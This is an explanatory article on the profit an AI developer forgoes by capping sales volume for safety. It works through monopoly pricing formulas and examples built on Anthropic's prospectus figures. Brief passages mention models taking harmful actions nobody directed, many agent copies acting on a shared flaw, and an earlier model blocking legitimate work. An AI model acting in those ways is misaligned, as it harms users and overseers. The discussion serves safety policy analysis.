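# Profit a developer gives up by limiting the volume of an AI service for safety

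## Volume, price and profit for an AI service

The developer of an AI service can reduce some risks by selling less of it, but it gives up profit if it sells less than the most profitable amount. The size of the loss depends on how customers respond to price, what each sale costs to serve, what rivals offer and how long the limit lasts. The basic economic theory predates AI and covers any seller that can choose how much to sell. Applying it to AI requires knowing how developers charge and what it costs them to answer a request.

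### How developers sell AI and what serving it costs

Developers count most AI usage in tokens, the small pieces of text, code or image that a model reads and writes. Many customers pay by the token, while individual users can pay a fixed monthly subscription, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* explains. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published unusually detailed figures for this business in its October 2026 prospectus, before offering shares to the public. In the first half of 2026, about $13.1 billion of its $16.28 billion in revenue came from business customers who paid by usage, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Many of these customers can cut their usage or leave at short notice. Anthropic has been trying to move them to multi-year contracts, in which the customer promises a minimum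 spend in return for cheaper tokens. Amazon's and Google's cloud services handled 47% of Anthropic's sales in 2025 and kept about 16 cents of each dollar, by the calculation in Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026).

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists that model's price as $8 per million input tokens (what the model reads) and $40 per million output tokens (what it writes). A request with 10,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens costs the customer 12 cents. A subscriber who sends one more request pays nothing extra, but the developer still has to run it.

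The marginal cost is the cost of serving one more unit of usage. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) explains this cost through the work a chip does to produce a token. The chip has to read the model's parameters (the numbers set in training) from memory and do arithmetic with them. One reading can serve a whole batch of requests. In the simplest case, the chip time per token is therefore either the reading time divided by the number of requests in the batch or the arithmetic time for one request, whichever is larger. While reading is the bottleneck, halving the batch doubles the cost per token. Once the arithmetic takes as long as the reading, a bigger batch saves nothing more. Output costs more than input because the model writes its tokens one after another but can read a prompt all at once. Erdil put the difference at roughly three to one for the models of the time.

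A volume limit raises the cost per token mainly when the release is very small. A developer with millions of users can halve its sales, use half as many machines and keep every batch full, so its cost per token hardly changes. Treating marginal cost as constant is therefore reasonable for large services. A release to a few dozen organisations may not fill its batches, which would make each token more expensive.

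Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that this left the company about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue, or 66 cents after partner fees and marketing. Both margins are averages, and the margin on one more sale could be lower if the developer has to rent extra computing at short notice. At least 66% of Anthropic's spending on computing went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude. Selling fewer tokens this month does not reduce that spending, so it counts as a fixed cost here.

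### The volume that earns the most

A demand curve shows how much customers buy at each price. In an invented example, customers buy no tokens from an AI service at $20 per million, and one trillion more a month for each dollar the price falls. At $12 they buy eight trillion. If each million tokens costs $4 to serve, the developer makes a profit of $8 per million, or $64 million a month. It would make $63 million at either $11, selling nine trillion tokens, or $13, selling seven trillion. Eight trillion tokens a month is therefore its profit-maximising scale, the sales volume at which profit in the current period is highest.

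Hao and Merrill (2026), in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, use the same set-up, with a single seller of AI tokens and a straight demand line. In simplified notation, their profit-maximising volume is

t* = (P − c) / 2δ

where P is the price at which customers stop buying, c is the cost of serving a token, and δ is the drop in price it takes to sell one more unit. For the invented service that gives (20 − 4) / (2 × 1) = 8. Hao and Merrill want to know how large a model such a seller should train, so in their version P rises with the quality of the model. They leave out both rivals and safety limits.

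Price elasticity, written ε, is the percentage fall in the quantity bought when the price rises by one percent. At $12, a one percent rise is 12 cents and cuts the developer's sales by 0.12 trillion tokens, or 1.5%, so ε is 1.5. Along a straight demand line, elasticity rises with the price, and at $16 it is 4.

Market elasticity is how much total AI usage responds to a general change in price, and firm elasticity is how much one developer's sales respond to a change in its own price. The two are easy to confuse, but firm elasticity is normally larger because a customer who finds one model too expensive can switch to another without giving up AI.

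A developer has market power if it can raise its price above marginal cost without losing all its customers. The invented developer has a lot of it, since it charges three times its cost. A textbook result is that, at the profit-maximising price, the margin as a share of the price equals 1/ε, where ε is the elasticity of demand. Here the margin is $8 out of $12, or two thirds, which equals 1/1.5. A developer whose rivals sold a perfect substitute at cost could not charge any margin.

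Suppose the developer limits sales to four trillion tokens a month for safety. Retained volume, f, is the volume sold under the limit as a share of the profit-maximising scale, so f = 0.5. Retained profit, R, is profit under the limit as a share of the highest attainable profit, with both measured before fixed costs. The developer gives up the remaining share, 1 − R. If it applies the limit by raising its price until customers want only four trillion tokens, its monthly figures change as follows.

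| | No limit | Limit at f = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens sold | 8 trillion | 4 trillion |
| Price per million tokens | $12 | $16 |
| Revenue | $96 million | $64 million |
| Cost of serving | $32 million | $16 million |
| Profit before fixed costs | $64 million | $48 million |
| Consumer surplus | $32 million | $8 million |

R is 48/64, or 0.75, so the developer gives up a quarter of its profit when it sells half as much. It could instead hold the price at $12 and ration sales, which means limiting them by quota, customer list or refusal, but it would keep less of its profit because it wouldn't get the higher price.

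### Four different losses

Revenue in the example falls by $32 million but profit falls by only $16 million, because the developer doesn't pay to serve the tokens it no longer sells. Press coverage of AI companies tends to focus on revenue, often run-rate revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. Anthropic's revenue of $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 gives a run rate of about $46 billion. A drop in run-rate revenue would be larger than the drop in profit, unless the company still had to pay in full for the computing it had set aside for those sales.

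"Profit" can also be measured in several ways. For the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic reported an adjusted operating income of $2.5 billion, an operating loss of $567 million and a net loss of $23.3 billion, all on $17 billion of revenue, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). R compares a different measure, revenue minus the cost of serving, with and without the limit. It leaves out research and other costs that the limit does not affect. A developer with high fixed costs can therefore have an R of 0.75 and still go from a profit to a loss.

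Company value is what investors would pay for the whole business, and it depends on the profits they expect over many years. It can move in the opposite direction from reported profit. Of Anthropic's $80.7 billion net loss in the first half of 2026, $72.4 billion came from a rise in the value of notes that investors can swap for shares, and similar instruments. Hindustan Times explains that the notes rose in value because the company did, and accounting rules record that rise as a loss. A limit that costs little profit this quarter could greatly reduce company value if customers settle in with a rival. If investors expect the limit to be short, it might barely reduce company value.

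The limit also reduces consumer surplus, which is the most customers would have been willing to pay minus what they paid. In the example it falls by $24 million a month, more than the developer loses. An estimate of the limit's cost to society would have to include this loss, but a developer that looks only at its own profit has no reason to count it, because none of it appears in the developer's accounts.

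### Why a developer might limit volume

Developers mostly try to make the model itself safer by training it to refuse dangerous requests and adding filters to block them. These measures miss some dangerous requests and stop some harmless ones. Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* reports that Anthropic told the press Fable 5.2 produced about 55% fewer unnecessary blocks in early testing than the version before it, so the earlier version was presumably blocking a fair amount of legitimate work. Filters also depend on the developer knowing what to look for, whereas selling less can help even when nobody has found the fault. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* quotes the first risk factor in the company's prospectus, which is that its models have behaved in unintended ways and may do so again, including by taking harmful actions that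 nobody directed.

One reason to limit volume is that fewer requests mean fewer chances for misuse. Mint reports that Anthropic estimates 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service, probably including other AI labs that trained their own models on Claude's answers. That would be roughly $1.7 to $2.3 billion of the $33 billion in revenue from the first nine months. Whether a volume limit removes these customers depends on how the developer applies it. A higher price drives away the people who value the service least, and they are unlikely to include a well-funded attacker.

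Another reason is that many copies of a model can act at once. In one demonstration, Fable 5.2 coordinated more than 1,000 agents (copies that carry out tasks on their own) for eight days to build a prototype operating system. If copies share a flaw, many may act on it before anyone notices. Limiting how much usage customers can buy reduces the number of copies they can run, but a cap on total sales would still allow one customer to run a thousand.

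A small deployment also gives the developer time to find and fix problems before most people have access, and the developer can monitor a hundred customers far more closely than a hundred million. A restricted release keeps deployment small by offering a model only to selected customers or only for some uses. Anthropic, for instance, sells Mythos 5.2 only to verified organisations in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences.

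Some risks hardly depend on sales volume. A thief who copies the model's parameters gets the whole model, whether the developer was selling eight trillion tokens a month or eight million. Copies used inside the company also keep running when sales are limited, and there may be many of them, given how Anthropic divides its computing.

Some harms are so large that the main concern is whether even one occurs. For these, halving the volume of requests comes close to halving the risk only if the risk was already small. Suppose, for illustration, that every request carries the same tiny, independent chance of leading to a catastrophe. If full volume would bring one catastrophe a year on average, halving it lowers the chance of at least one in a year from 63% to 39%. If full volume would bring ten, halving it lowers that chance from 99.995% to 99.3%, which hardly justifies the lost profit.

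### Why the size of the loss matters

Whether a developer adopts a volume limit may depend on how much profit the limit costs. In *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, Buck Shlegeris, who works on AI safety at Redwood Research, describes a developer that will give up only a certain amount of usefulness for safety, its safety budget. Ordinary safeguards use little of this budget. The largest sacrifices can include not training or not deploying a model whose risks the developer cannot handle. A volume limit falls somewhere between.

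Shlegeris considers two kinds of developer. One shares the concerns of safety advocates but is in a hurry, perhaps because a less careful competitor is a year behind. The other cares much less about the risks and makes concessions because others have leverage over it, such as valuable employees who might quit. In the simplest versions of both cases, the developer adopts the measures that provide the most safety per unit of cost. People who want more safety can then invent cheaper measures or persuade the developer to increase its safety budget.

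In that setting, a wrong estimate of the loss can lead to a bad decision. Suppose the invented developer is willing to give up 30% of its profit. If its managers assume that halving the volume halves the profit, they will reject the limit, even though it would cost only 25%. They could also underestimate the loss if they overlook rivals or later sales. Profit is only part of what Shlegeris means by usefulness, which can also include how fast the developer progresses towards its goals, so R does not measure the full loss of usefulness.

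Shlegeris says that companies often do not trade off cost and risk reduction efficiently. When the pressure comes from regulators, the public or poorly informed staff, the company will do what satisfies them, which may have little to do with how much risk a measure removes. Cost still matters, but it may matter less than whether outsiders can understand and check a measure, and which groups like it. A volume limit might do fairly well by these criteria, since a short customer list is easy to explain. For the same reason, a company could win approval with a limit that sounds strict but removes very little risk. Shlegeris expects both efficient and inefficient cases to occur as AI becomes catastrophically dangerous.

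The law allows at least one developer to give up some profit. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and its stated public purpose. That duty does not specify how much profit to give up. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as playing down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and concludes that Anthropic would slow its work at the frontier only if the whole industry did. If that is right, Anthropic would give up little profit for safety when acting alone, and would be much more likely to adopt a limit that costs a few percent of its profit than one that costs a quarter.

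## Why a moderate cut costs little when demand is a straight line

The invented developer halved its sales and kept three quarters of its profit. Any developer that has the market to itself, faces a straight demand line and pays a constant cost per token would keep the same share if it halved its sales, whether it sells a cheap chatbot or an expensive research model. This result follows from textbook monopoly theory in a few lines of algebra, and it is the strongest argument that a developer with market power can limit its volume without giving up much profit.

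### From the demand line to the loss

The demand line is P = a − bQ, where P is now the price charged and Q is the quantity sold. Customers stop buying when the price reaches a, selling one more unit requires lowering the price by b, and each unit costs c to serve.

To sell one more unit, the developer has to lower its price on all the units it was already selling, so the extra unit adds less to revenue than its price. For a straight demand line, McGraw Hill's *Monopoly price exceeds marginal revenue* gives the extra revenue as a − 2bQ, which falls twice as fast as the price does. Selling more pays until this extra revenue has dropped to c. That gives the same best quantity as the formula from Hao and Merrill, in different letters:

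Q* = (a − c) / 2b

Profit is (P − c)Q, or (a − c)Q − bQ², and at Q* it comes to (a − c)² / 4b. If the developer sells only the fraction f of Q*, putting fQ* into the same expression gives a profit of f(2 − f) × (a − c)² / 4b. Dividing by the highest profit leaves

R = f(2 − f)

The letters a, b and c all cancel out of R. In the model that Hao and Merrill use, training a better AI raises a, and giving it more parameters raises c. Both change the profit in dollars, but neither changes R. A 10% cut in sales costs 1% of profit, a 50% cut costs 25% and a 90% cut costs 81%.

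Suppose a developer sells only output tokens, at the $40 per million that Anthropic charges for Fable 5.2, and that serving them costs $6 per million. That cost is 15% of the price, in line with the Tom's Hardware estimate for Anthropic as a whole. When demand is a straight line, the most profitable price is halfway between the serving cost, c, and the price at which customers stop buying, a. If $40 is the most profitable price, a must be $74. Suppose also that the developer sells 10 trillion tokens a month at $40. The demand line and the volume are invented.

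| Cut in sales | Tokens sold (trillion) | Price per million | Revenue ($ million) | Profit before fixed costs ($ million) | Profit given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | $40.00 | 400 | 340 | 0% |
| 10% | 9 | $43.40 | 390.6 | 336.6 | 1% |
| 25% | 7.5 | $48.50 | 363.8 | 318.8 | 6.25% |
| 50% | 5 | $57.00 | 285 | 255 | 25% |
| 90% | 1 | $70.60 | 70.6 | 64.6 | 81% |

With a 10% cut, the developer sells a trillion fewer tokens and loses a margin of $34 on each million of them, or $34 million in total. It also earns $3.40 more per million on the nine trillion tokens it still sells, which recovers $30.6 million, or 90% of the loss. In general, the share of the lost margin it recovers equals f, the share of the original volume it still sells, so the recovered share shrinks as the cut deepens. With a 90% cut, the price is much higher, but the developer sells only a trillion tokens at that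 price and recovers just 10% of the lost margin.

Each further cut therefore costs more than the one before. Going from no cut to 10% costs the developer $3.4 million a month, while going from 80% to 90% costs $57.8 million. By the same formula, the deepest cut a developer can afford, as a share of its sales, is the square root of the share of profit it is willing to lose. A developer willing to lose 30% of its profit could cut its sales by about 55%, and one willing to lose only 1% could still cut them by 10%.

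Revenue falls by more than profit in these middle rows. In the first of them, revenue falls by 2.35% and profit by 1%. If m is the margin as a share of the original price, the developer keeps f[1 + m(1 − f)] of its revenue. Revenue and profit therefore fall by the same share only when serving costs nothing (m = 1). With the margin of 0.85 used here, halving sales reduces revenue by 28.75% and profit by 25%. With a margin of 10%, the same cut would reduce revenue by 47.5%, but profit would still fall by 25%.

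### The flat top of the profit curve

The low price of a small cut does not require a straight demand line. If profit changes smoothly with quantity, the curve is level at its highest point: selling slightly more or slightly less makes almost no difference. Near that point, R is roughly

R ≈ 1 − k(1 − f)²

where k measures how sharply the curve bends. For a straight demand line k is 1 and the formula is exact. With a k of 2, a 10% cut would cost about 2% of profit, still far less than 10%. Other shapes of demand, such as one with constant elasticity, have their own k.

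Economists have used this argument mainly to explain why firms don't change their prices when conditions change. *Almost-Maximization as a Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (Dixon, 2019) describes a range of prices around the best one that all earn almost the maximum profit. The idea comes from George Akerlof and Janet Yellen, who argued that a firm that fails to adjust its price after a shock loses much less than the size of the shock. The effect on customers may be much larger. In the model in *Demand Disturbances and Aggregate Fluctuations*, policies that cost firms only "second order" profits, meaning losses that grow with the square of the change, still shift output and employment in proportion to the change. A developer that limits volume for safety likewise wants a large change in output for a small loss of profit.

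The argument works only if the profit curve is smooth and has a single peak. Dixon gives an Olympic final as an example of a curve that is not smooth, because a tiny error can turn gold into bronze. An AI developer could face a similar sudden loss if one huge customer needed a guaranteed volume and would cancel its whole contract if it got any less.

Dixon also describes a case where profit has two peaks, so a firm can earn almost the maximum at a volume far from the most profitable one. Suppose ordinary users would buy 10 trillion tokens a month at up to $10 per million, specialists would buy one trillion at up to $90, and serving costs $1 per million. Selling to everyone at $10 earns $99 million. Selling only to the specialists at $90 earns $89 million, so cutting volume by 91% loses only about a tenth of the profit. But a developer that halves its volume still has to charge $10 to attract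 any ordinary users, and it loses half its profit. If AI demand looks like this, a moderate limit costs the developer much more than a strict one that keeps only the specialists.

### One seller, one price, one product

Hao and Merrill acknowledge that their model has a single seller and that competition could change what firms do. Competition matters even more here, because most of the recovered profit comes from customers who pay the higher price, and with competition they could go to a rival instead.

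In Dixon's account of perfect competition, free entry eliminates profits above a normal return, and firms that do not maximise profit do not survive. *Demand Disturbances and Aggregate Fluctuations* shows that the profit curve can be flat near its peak in competitive markets too, but even a small loss can put a firm out of business if it earns only a normal return. A developer with market power has both a flat peak and some profit it can give up.

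The assumption of a single price is false, though it matters less. On one Anthropic price list, a million output tokens from Mythos 5.1 cost $50 at the standard rate, $55 if the processing has to stay in the United States, and $25 in batch processing, where customers submit work in bulk and wait for the results. If the developer could, in theory, charge every customer the most that customer would pay, it would sell twice as much as a seller with one price, 20 trillion tokens a month in the Fable example, and make $680 million. If a limit removed the lowest-paying sales first, R would again be f(2 − f). Halving sales would still cost a quarter of the profit, but the loss would be $170 million instead of $85 million.

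Developers also sell several products that compete with each other. The Information reports that OpenAI expected subscribers to ChatGPT Go, its $8-a-month plan, to grow about 36-fold to 112 million within a year. It expected subscribers to the more expensive ChatGPT Plus to fall by 80% to about nine million over the same year, with tens of millions of people downgrading. If customers switch plans that readily, a developer that restricts its best model will keep some of them on a weaker one, and applying the formula to the restricted model alone would overstate the company's loss. If the limit covered all the company's products, those customers could not switch to an unrestricted one.

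The formula also applies only if the developer knows which price and volume maximize its profit. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he personally chose the $200 monthly price of ChatGPT Pro and expected it to make money. Fortune (2025) reports that it lost money. A small pricing mistake loses little profit because profit changes slowly near its maximum, but this also makes the mistake hard to detect. In the Fable example, every price from $36.60 to $43.40 earns at least 99% of the maximum, and ordinary monthly swings in demand would hide a difference of 1%. A 10% cut in volume would raise profit by 1% if the developer had unknowingly been selling 10% too much, but lower it by 2.6% if it had been selling 10% too little.

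Finally, the formula holds only if the developer makes the cut by raising its price and not by rationing.

### When the developer does not start at the summit

R is measured against the highest attainable profit, but managers are more likely to compare profit under a limit with their current profit. The two comparisons can differ a lot if the developer currently sells much more or less than Q*.

Suppose the developer in the Fable example charges $23 to attract users. It sells 15 trillion tokens a month, 50% more than Q*, and makes $255 million. Halving its sales would raise the price to $48.50 and increase profit by 25%, to $318.8 million. Current profit would fall below $255 million only if the developer cut sales by more than two thirds.

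AI developers may well have been in this position, at least with subscriptions. In March 2026, Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* reported that fierce competition had pushed prices down and left consumer subscriptions heavily subsidised. The research firm SemiAnalysis bought every plan OpenAI and Anthropic offered and worked out how much usage each allowed. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI costs spike as subscriptions hit pricing wall*, a $200 ChatGPT plan could yield up to $14,000 of usage at API prices, the per-token rates developers charge for access through software.

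Few subscribers use that much, but a subscriber can be unprofitable without reaching the maximum. In *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit*, the programmer Simon Willison, who reports moderately heavy use, counted 30 days of tokens at list prices. He used about $1,200 of Claude tokens on a $100 plan and $980 of OpenAI tokens on another. If serving costs 15% of the list price, the Claude tokens cost Anthropic about $180, or $80 more than Willison paid. The true cost may be lower, because discounts and subscriptions bring Anthropic's average revenue per token below its list prices. Tom's Guide's *'The math doesn't work'* puts Anthropic's break-even point at roughly 20% of the maximum usage on its cheaper plans and 10% on the most expensive. Above that point, each token the company withholds saves it money, provided the subscriber doesn't cancel.

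These figures do not show that the companies sell too much overall. Axios wrote in March that a lab was in effect losing money on every complex query, but Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was far above its serving costs. Willison also notes that large business customers now pay API prices, so the subsidy is probably concentrated among heavy subscribers. The subsidy is also deliberate. Tom's Guide describes cheap plans as a way to build habits and win market share, so a cut that raises profit today could reduce sales later.

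A developer might also price low because it values wide access. *Price of Intelligence* (Lehr and Restrepo, 2025) models an AI monopolist that cares about more than profit. The firm sets its margin as a share of price at M/ε, where ε is the price elasticity of demand. M is 1 for a pure profit-maximiser, lower for a firm that also values the benefit to customers, and higher for a firm that wants to avoid disrupting jobs. When demand is a straight line, the firm sells 2/(1 + M) times Q*, the profit-maximising volume. The paper uses an M of 0.5 for a firm willing to trade a dollar of profit for two dollars of value to the economy. Such a firm sells a third more than Q*, so a 25% safety cut would bring it to Q* and raise its profit by 12.5%. A firm with an M of 1.5 sells 20% less than Q* even without a safety cut, giving up 4% of the maximum profit.

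Lehr and Restrepo conclude that a socially minded developer with market power should mostly refrain from using that power and charge less. Their conclusion applies only to AI that poses no existential risk, so it is not an argument against limiting volume to reduce that risk.

A developer that already sells less than the most profitable volume loses more profit from a further cut than it would from the same cut starting at that volume. According to Anthropic's prospectus, as quoted by Tom's Hardware, customer demand has consistently exceeded the computing available. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that paying customers ran into usage limits and outages as a result. Labs often have to buy computing before they know how much demand there will be, and those that buy too little cannot serve everyone.

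Suppose a shortage limits the developer in the Fable example to five trillion tokens a month, half of Q*. If it has raised its price to $57 to reduce demand to that volume, its monthly profit is $255 million, and cutting volume by a further 10% reduces that profit by 7%. If it has kept the price at $40 and imposed quotas, as the usage limits suggest some developers do, its monthly profit is $170 million, and the same cut reduces it by 10%. Either loss is several times the 1% that the formula gives for a developer starting at Q*.

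The developer with quotas could offset the loss by also raising its price. At 4.5 trillion tokens and $58.70, it would make $237 million a month, more than before the cut. But it could have made $255 million by raising the price to $57 without the cut, so the safety limit would still cost it $18 million a month.

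## Why a deep cut can keep much of the profit when elasticity is constant

With a straight demand line, a 90% cut in sales costs the developer 81% of its profit, because no customer will pay much more than the current price. In the Fable example, no customer would pay more than $74 per million tokens, less than twice the $40 the developer charged. If a few customers would pay hundreds of dollars, the developer could sell only to them and keep far more of its profit.

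Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in an early 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the value of a model's tokens varies widely. Tokens that explain how to restart a Mac may be worth a dollar or a few cents, while tokens that show a drug company how to rearrange a molecule could be worth "tens of millions of dollars". Amodei was discussing how to charge for AI, and he expected some developers to charge for results or by the hour. But if he is right about the range, a few uses could bring in most of the profit, and a developer that limited its volume to those uses might lose little of it.

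At a single price per token, the drug company pays the same rate as the Mac owner, so the valuable uses bring in no more profit per token than the trivial ones until the developer raises its price. How far it can raise the price depends on what customers expect an answer to be worth before they see it. If one session in 100,000 produces a suggestion worth $10 million and the rest produce nothing, a session is worth $100 on average to the drug company, which is still much more than the Mac advice is worth.

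Anthropic's concentrated revenue isn't good evidence for the claim, because it reflects how much customers spend in total, and the claim is about how much they would pay per token. Its five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and about 250 customers each brought in at least $10 million over a year, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). But a software company could spend $50 million on tokens that are each worth barely more than their price. If the price tripled, the company would have a strong reason to look for a cheaper model.

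### Retained profit when elasticity is constant

One simple way to model a few customers with very high-value uses is to assume that the price elasticity, ε, is the same at every price. Demand is then

Q = A / P^ε

where A sets the size of the market. If ε is 2, doubling the price always cuts sales to a quarter, whether the price starts at $10 or $1,000. On a straight line, by contrast, elasticity rises with the price until the last customer leaves.

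The most profitable price follows from the rule that the margin, as a share of the price, equals 1/ε. Rearranged, the rule gives

P* = cε / (ε − 1)

where c is again the cost of serving one more unit. The University of Oxford's *Week 6* (2007), a set of teaching notes on monopoly, reaches an equivalent formula by writing out the profit and finding where its slope is zero. With an ε of 2, the best price is twice the serving cost.

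Now suppose the developer sells only the fraction f of its profit-maximising volume, Q*. To reduce demand that far, it has to multiply its price by f^(−1/ε). Its profit becomes

fQ* × (P* × f^(−1/ε) − c)

Dividing this by the highest profit, Q*(P* − c), and replacing c with P*(ε − 1)/ε leaves

R = ε × f^(1 − 1/ε) − (ε − 1) × f

The first term is revenue and the second is the cost of serving, both as multiples of the highest profit. As with the straight line, the size of the market cancels out, but the developer still needs to know the elasticity, ε, to work out its loss.

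Suppose a service costs $20 per million tokens to run and its demand has a constant elasticity ε of 2. The developer maximizes profit by charging $40 per million tokens, which sells 10 trillion tokens a month and makes a profit of $200 million. If it cuts sales to one trillion tokens, it can charge $126.49 and make $106.5 million, or 53% of the maximum profit. Revenue falls by 68%, from $400 million to $126.5 million.

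For this elasticity, the share of profit given up simplifies to (1 − √f)². A developer willing to lose 30% of its profit could cut its sales by about 80%, compared with 55% on a straight-line demand curve.

### An intermediate curve

The semi-log curve lies between these two cases. Each extra dollar on the price loses the same percentage of sales, so the demand curve is

P = a − s × ln Q

where ln is the natural logarithm and s measures how slowly sales fall as the price rises. The most profitable margin is s dollars per unit. Selling fQ* raises the price by −s × ln f, so the margin grows from s to s(1 − ln f), and

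R = f(1 − ln f)

With this demand curve, a 90% cut leaves 33% of the profit for any values of a and s. Demand never reaches zero, however high the price, but it falls much faster as the price rises than it does under constant elasticity.

*Functional Forms for Tractable Economic Models* (2016) places all three curves in one family, with a price equal to a constant plus a multiple of Q^(−t). Applying the same algebra to the whole family gives

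R = [f^(1 − t) − (1 − t)f] / t

The straight line has t = −1, constant elasticity has t = 1/ε, and the semi-log curve is the limit as t approaches zero. The formula also gives the sharpness of the profit curve's peak, k = (1 − t)/2, which is 1 for the straight line, 0.5 for the semi-log curve and 0.25 for constant elasticity with ε = 2.

The table compares the profit the developer keeps under three cuts. It also lists the margin each curve implies before the cut and the price at which the developer would sell only a tenth as much.

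| Demand curve | Margin before the cut | R at f = 0.9 | R at f = 0.5 | R at f = 0.1 | Price at f = 0.1, as a multiple of the old price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Any | 99% | 75% | 19% | At most 1.9 |
| Semi-log | Any | 99.5% | 85% | 33% | At most 3.3 |
| Constant, ε = 4 | 25% | 99.6% | 88% | 41% | 1.8 |
| Constant, ε = 2 | 50% | 99.7% | 91% | 53% | 3.2 |
| Constant, ε = 1.5 | 67% | 99.8% | 94% | 65% | 4.6 |
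| Constant, ε = 1.1 | 91% | 99.95% | 98% | 88% | 8.1 |

A 10% cut in volume reduces profit by at most 1%, and a 50% cut reduces it by at most 25%. After a 90% cut, the developer keeps between 19% and 88% of its profit. Keeping a share near the top of that range requires the largest price rises. With an elasticity of 1.1, a developer keeps 88% only if customers will still buy a tenth of the old volume at eight times the old price.

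### Three curves through the same point

The constant-elasticity rows describe different businesses, with margins as far apart as 25% and 91%. The Fable example allows a fairer comparison. Its price of $40 and serving cost of $6 give a margin of 85%, so if $40 is the most profitable price, ε must be 1/0.85, or about 1.18, at that point. A straight-line, a semi-log and a constant-elasticity demand curve can all pass through that point with that elasticity. A developer that had only made small price changes could not tell which curve it faced.

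For a 10% cut, the three curves give prices of $43.40, $43.58 and $43.75. For a 50% cut, they give $57, $64 and $72, and the developer keeps 75%, 85% or 97% of its profit. For a 90% cut, the prices are $71, $118 and $283, and the developer keeps 19%, 33% or 82%.

Under two common assumptions about demand, R is lowest when the demand curve is a straight line and highest when elasticity is constant. One assumption is that demand is convex, which means that each extra dollar on the price loses fewer sales than the dollar before. A convex curve never falls below the straight line that touches it at the current price. The developer can therefore charge at least the straight-line price for any smaller volume, so its R is at least f(2 − f).

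The other assumption is Marshall's second law, that demand becomes more elastic as the price rises. If it holds, the developer cannot charge more than the constant-elasticity price, so the constant-elasticity formula gives the highest possible R. When both assumptions hold, the developer in the Fable example keeps between 75% and 97% of its profit after halving its sales, but between 19% and 82% after cutting them by 90%.

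*Robust Bounds for Welfare Analysis* (Kang and Vasserman, 2022) proves a similar result for consumer surplus. When economists know the price and quantity at two points and both assumptions hold, a straight line between the points gives the largest possible loss to customers from a price rise, and constant elasticity gives the smallest. Economists often choose one of these curves for convenience, so they may unintentionally pick an extreme estimate.

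A developer might learn something about its demand curve from how its most profitable price responds to costs. If serving costs fall by a dollar, a monopolist with a straight-line demand curve should lower its price by 50 cents. With a semi-log curve it should lower the price by a dollar, and with a constant elasticity of 2, by two dollars. In practice AI prices also change when rivals cut theirs or better models arrive, so it would be hard to isolate the effect of cost.

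### Why elasticity might fall as the price rises

Marshall's second law may not hold for AI. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) ranks small developers building prototypes as the customers most sensitive to price, followed by consumer chat services, business software that relies on AI, and real-time uses such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars. The paper does not measure any of the elasticities, so the ranking is an assumption, but it seems plausible.

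If customers differ widely in how sensitive they are to price, the most sensitive leave first when the price rises. Those who remain are less sensitive, so the elasticity of total demand can fall, and a deep cut in volume can reduce profit even less than it would if elasticity were constant.

Suppose half of a service's tokens go to hobbyists with an elasticity of 4 and half to hospitals with an elasticity of 1.2. The average is 2.6, so the current price maximizes profit if serving costs are about 62% of it. Tripling the price removes almost 99% of the hobbyists' usage and 73% of the hospitals'. Total sales fall by 86%, but the developer keeps 87% of its profit. If every customer had an elasticity of 2.6, the same 86% cut in sales would leave the developer with 55% of its profit.

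This is the best case for the claim that a few valuable uses bring in most of the profit. It depends on hospitals having no good alternative when the price triples.

### When customers have an alternative

On a constant-elasticity curve, demand never falls to zero, however high the price. With an ε of 2, customers would still buy a millionth of the original volume at a thousand times the original price. Diewert, in *Estimating the Benefits of New Products*, objects to the same feature in a method for valuing new products, because it implies that no finite price would stop customers from buying. Hao and Merrill's straight demand line avoids the problem because it reaches zero demand at a finite price.

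The most a customer will pay is roughly the cost of the next-best way to do the task, plus whatever the better model's advantages are worth. Suppose a rival charges $30 per million tokens, and checking its model's output takes an extra $30 of staff time per million tokens. The customer would pay up to $60 per million tokens for the better model. Even if the answer were worth $10 million, that limit would not rise as long as the rival's model, with the extra checking, could find the same answer.

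In the interview with Amodei, Patel similarly said that a lab's margin is limited by how good the alternative is. Amodei replied that he expected only a few large developers, whose models would be good at different things, so margins would be above zero but not astronomical. He may well be right, but cutting volume by 90% can require a price several times higher than the one that gives the developer its ordinary margin.

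If no customer of the earlier service with an ε of 2 will pay more than 1.5 times the old price, the developer reaches that ceiling when f falls to 1/1.5², or 0.44. At that point it still keeps 89% of its profit. If it cuts volume further, it can no longer raise the price and has to turn away customers who would have paid the ceiling price.

The old margin was half the old price. At the ceiling, the developer earns 1.5 minus 0.5, or one whole old price, on each unit, which is twice the old margin. Below an f of 0.44, therefore,

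R = 2f

When f is 0.1, the developer keeps 20% of its profit instead of 53%. This is close to the 19% it would keep with a straight demand line, where the margin also approaches twice its old level as sales approach zero. A developer willing to lose 30% of its profit can now cut sales by at most 65%, instead of 80%.

A lower ceiling can make the loss larger than with straight-line demand. If customers leave at 1.2 times the old price, halving sales leaves 70% of the profit, compared with 75% for the straight line. The rule that a developer keeps at least f(2 − f) no longer holds, because the sudden drop in demand at the ceiling means the curve is no longer convex.

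#### Older and cheaper models

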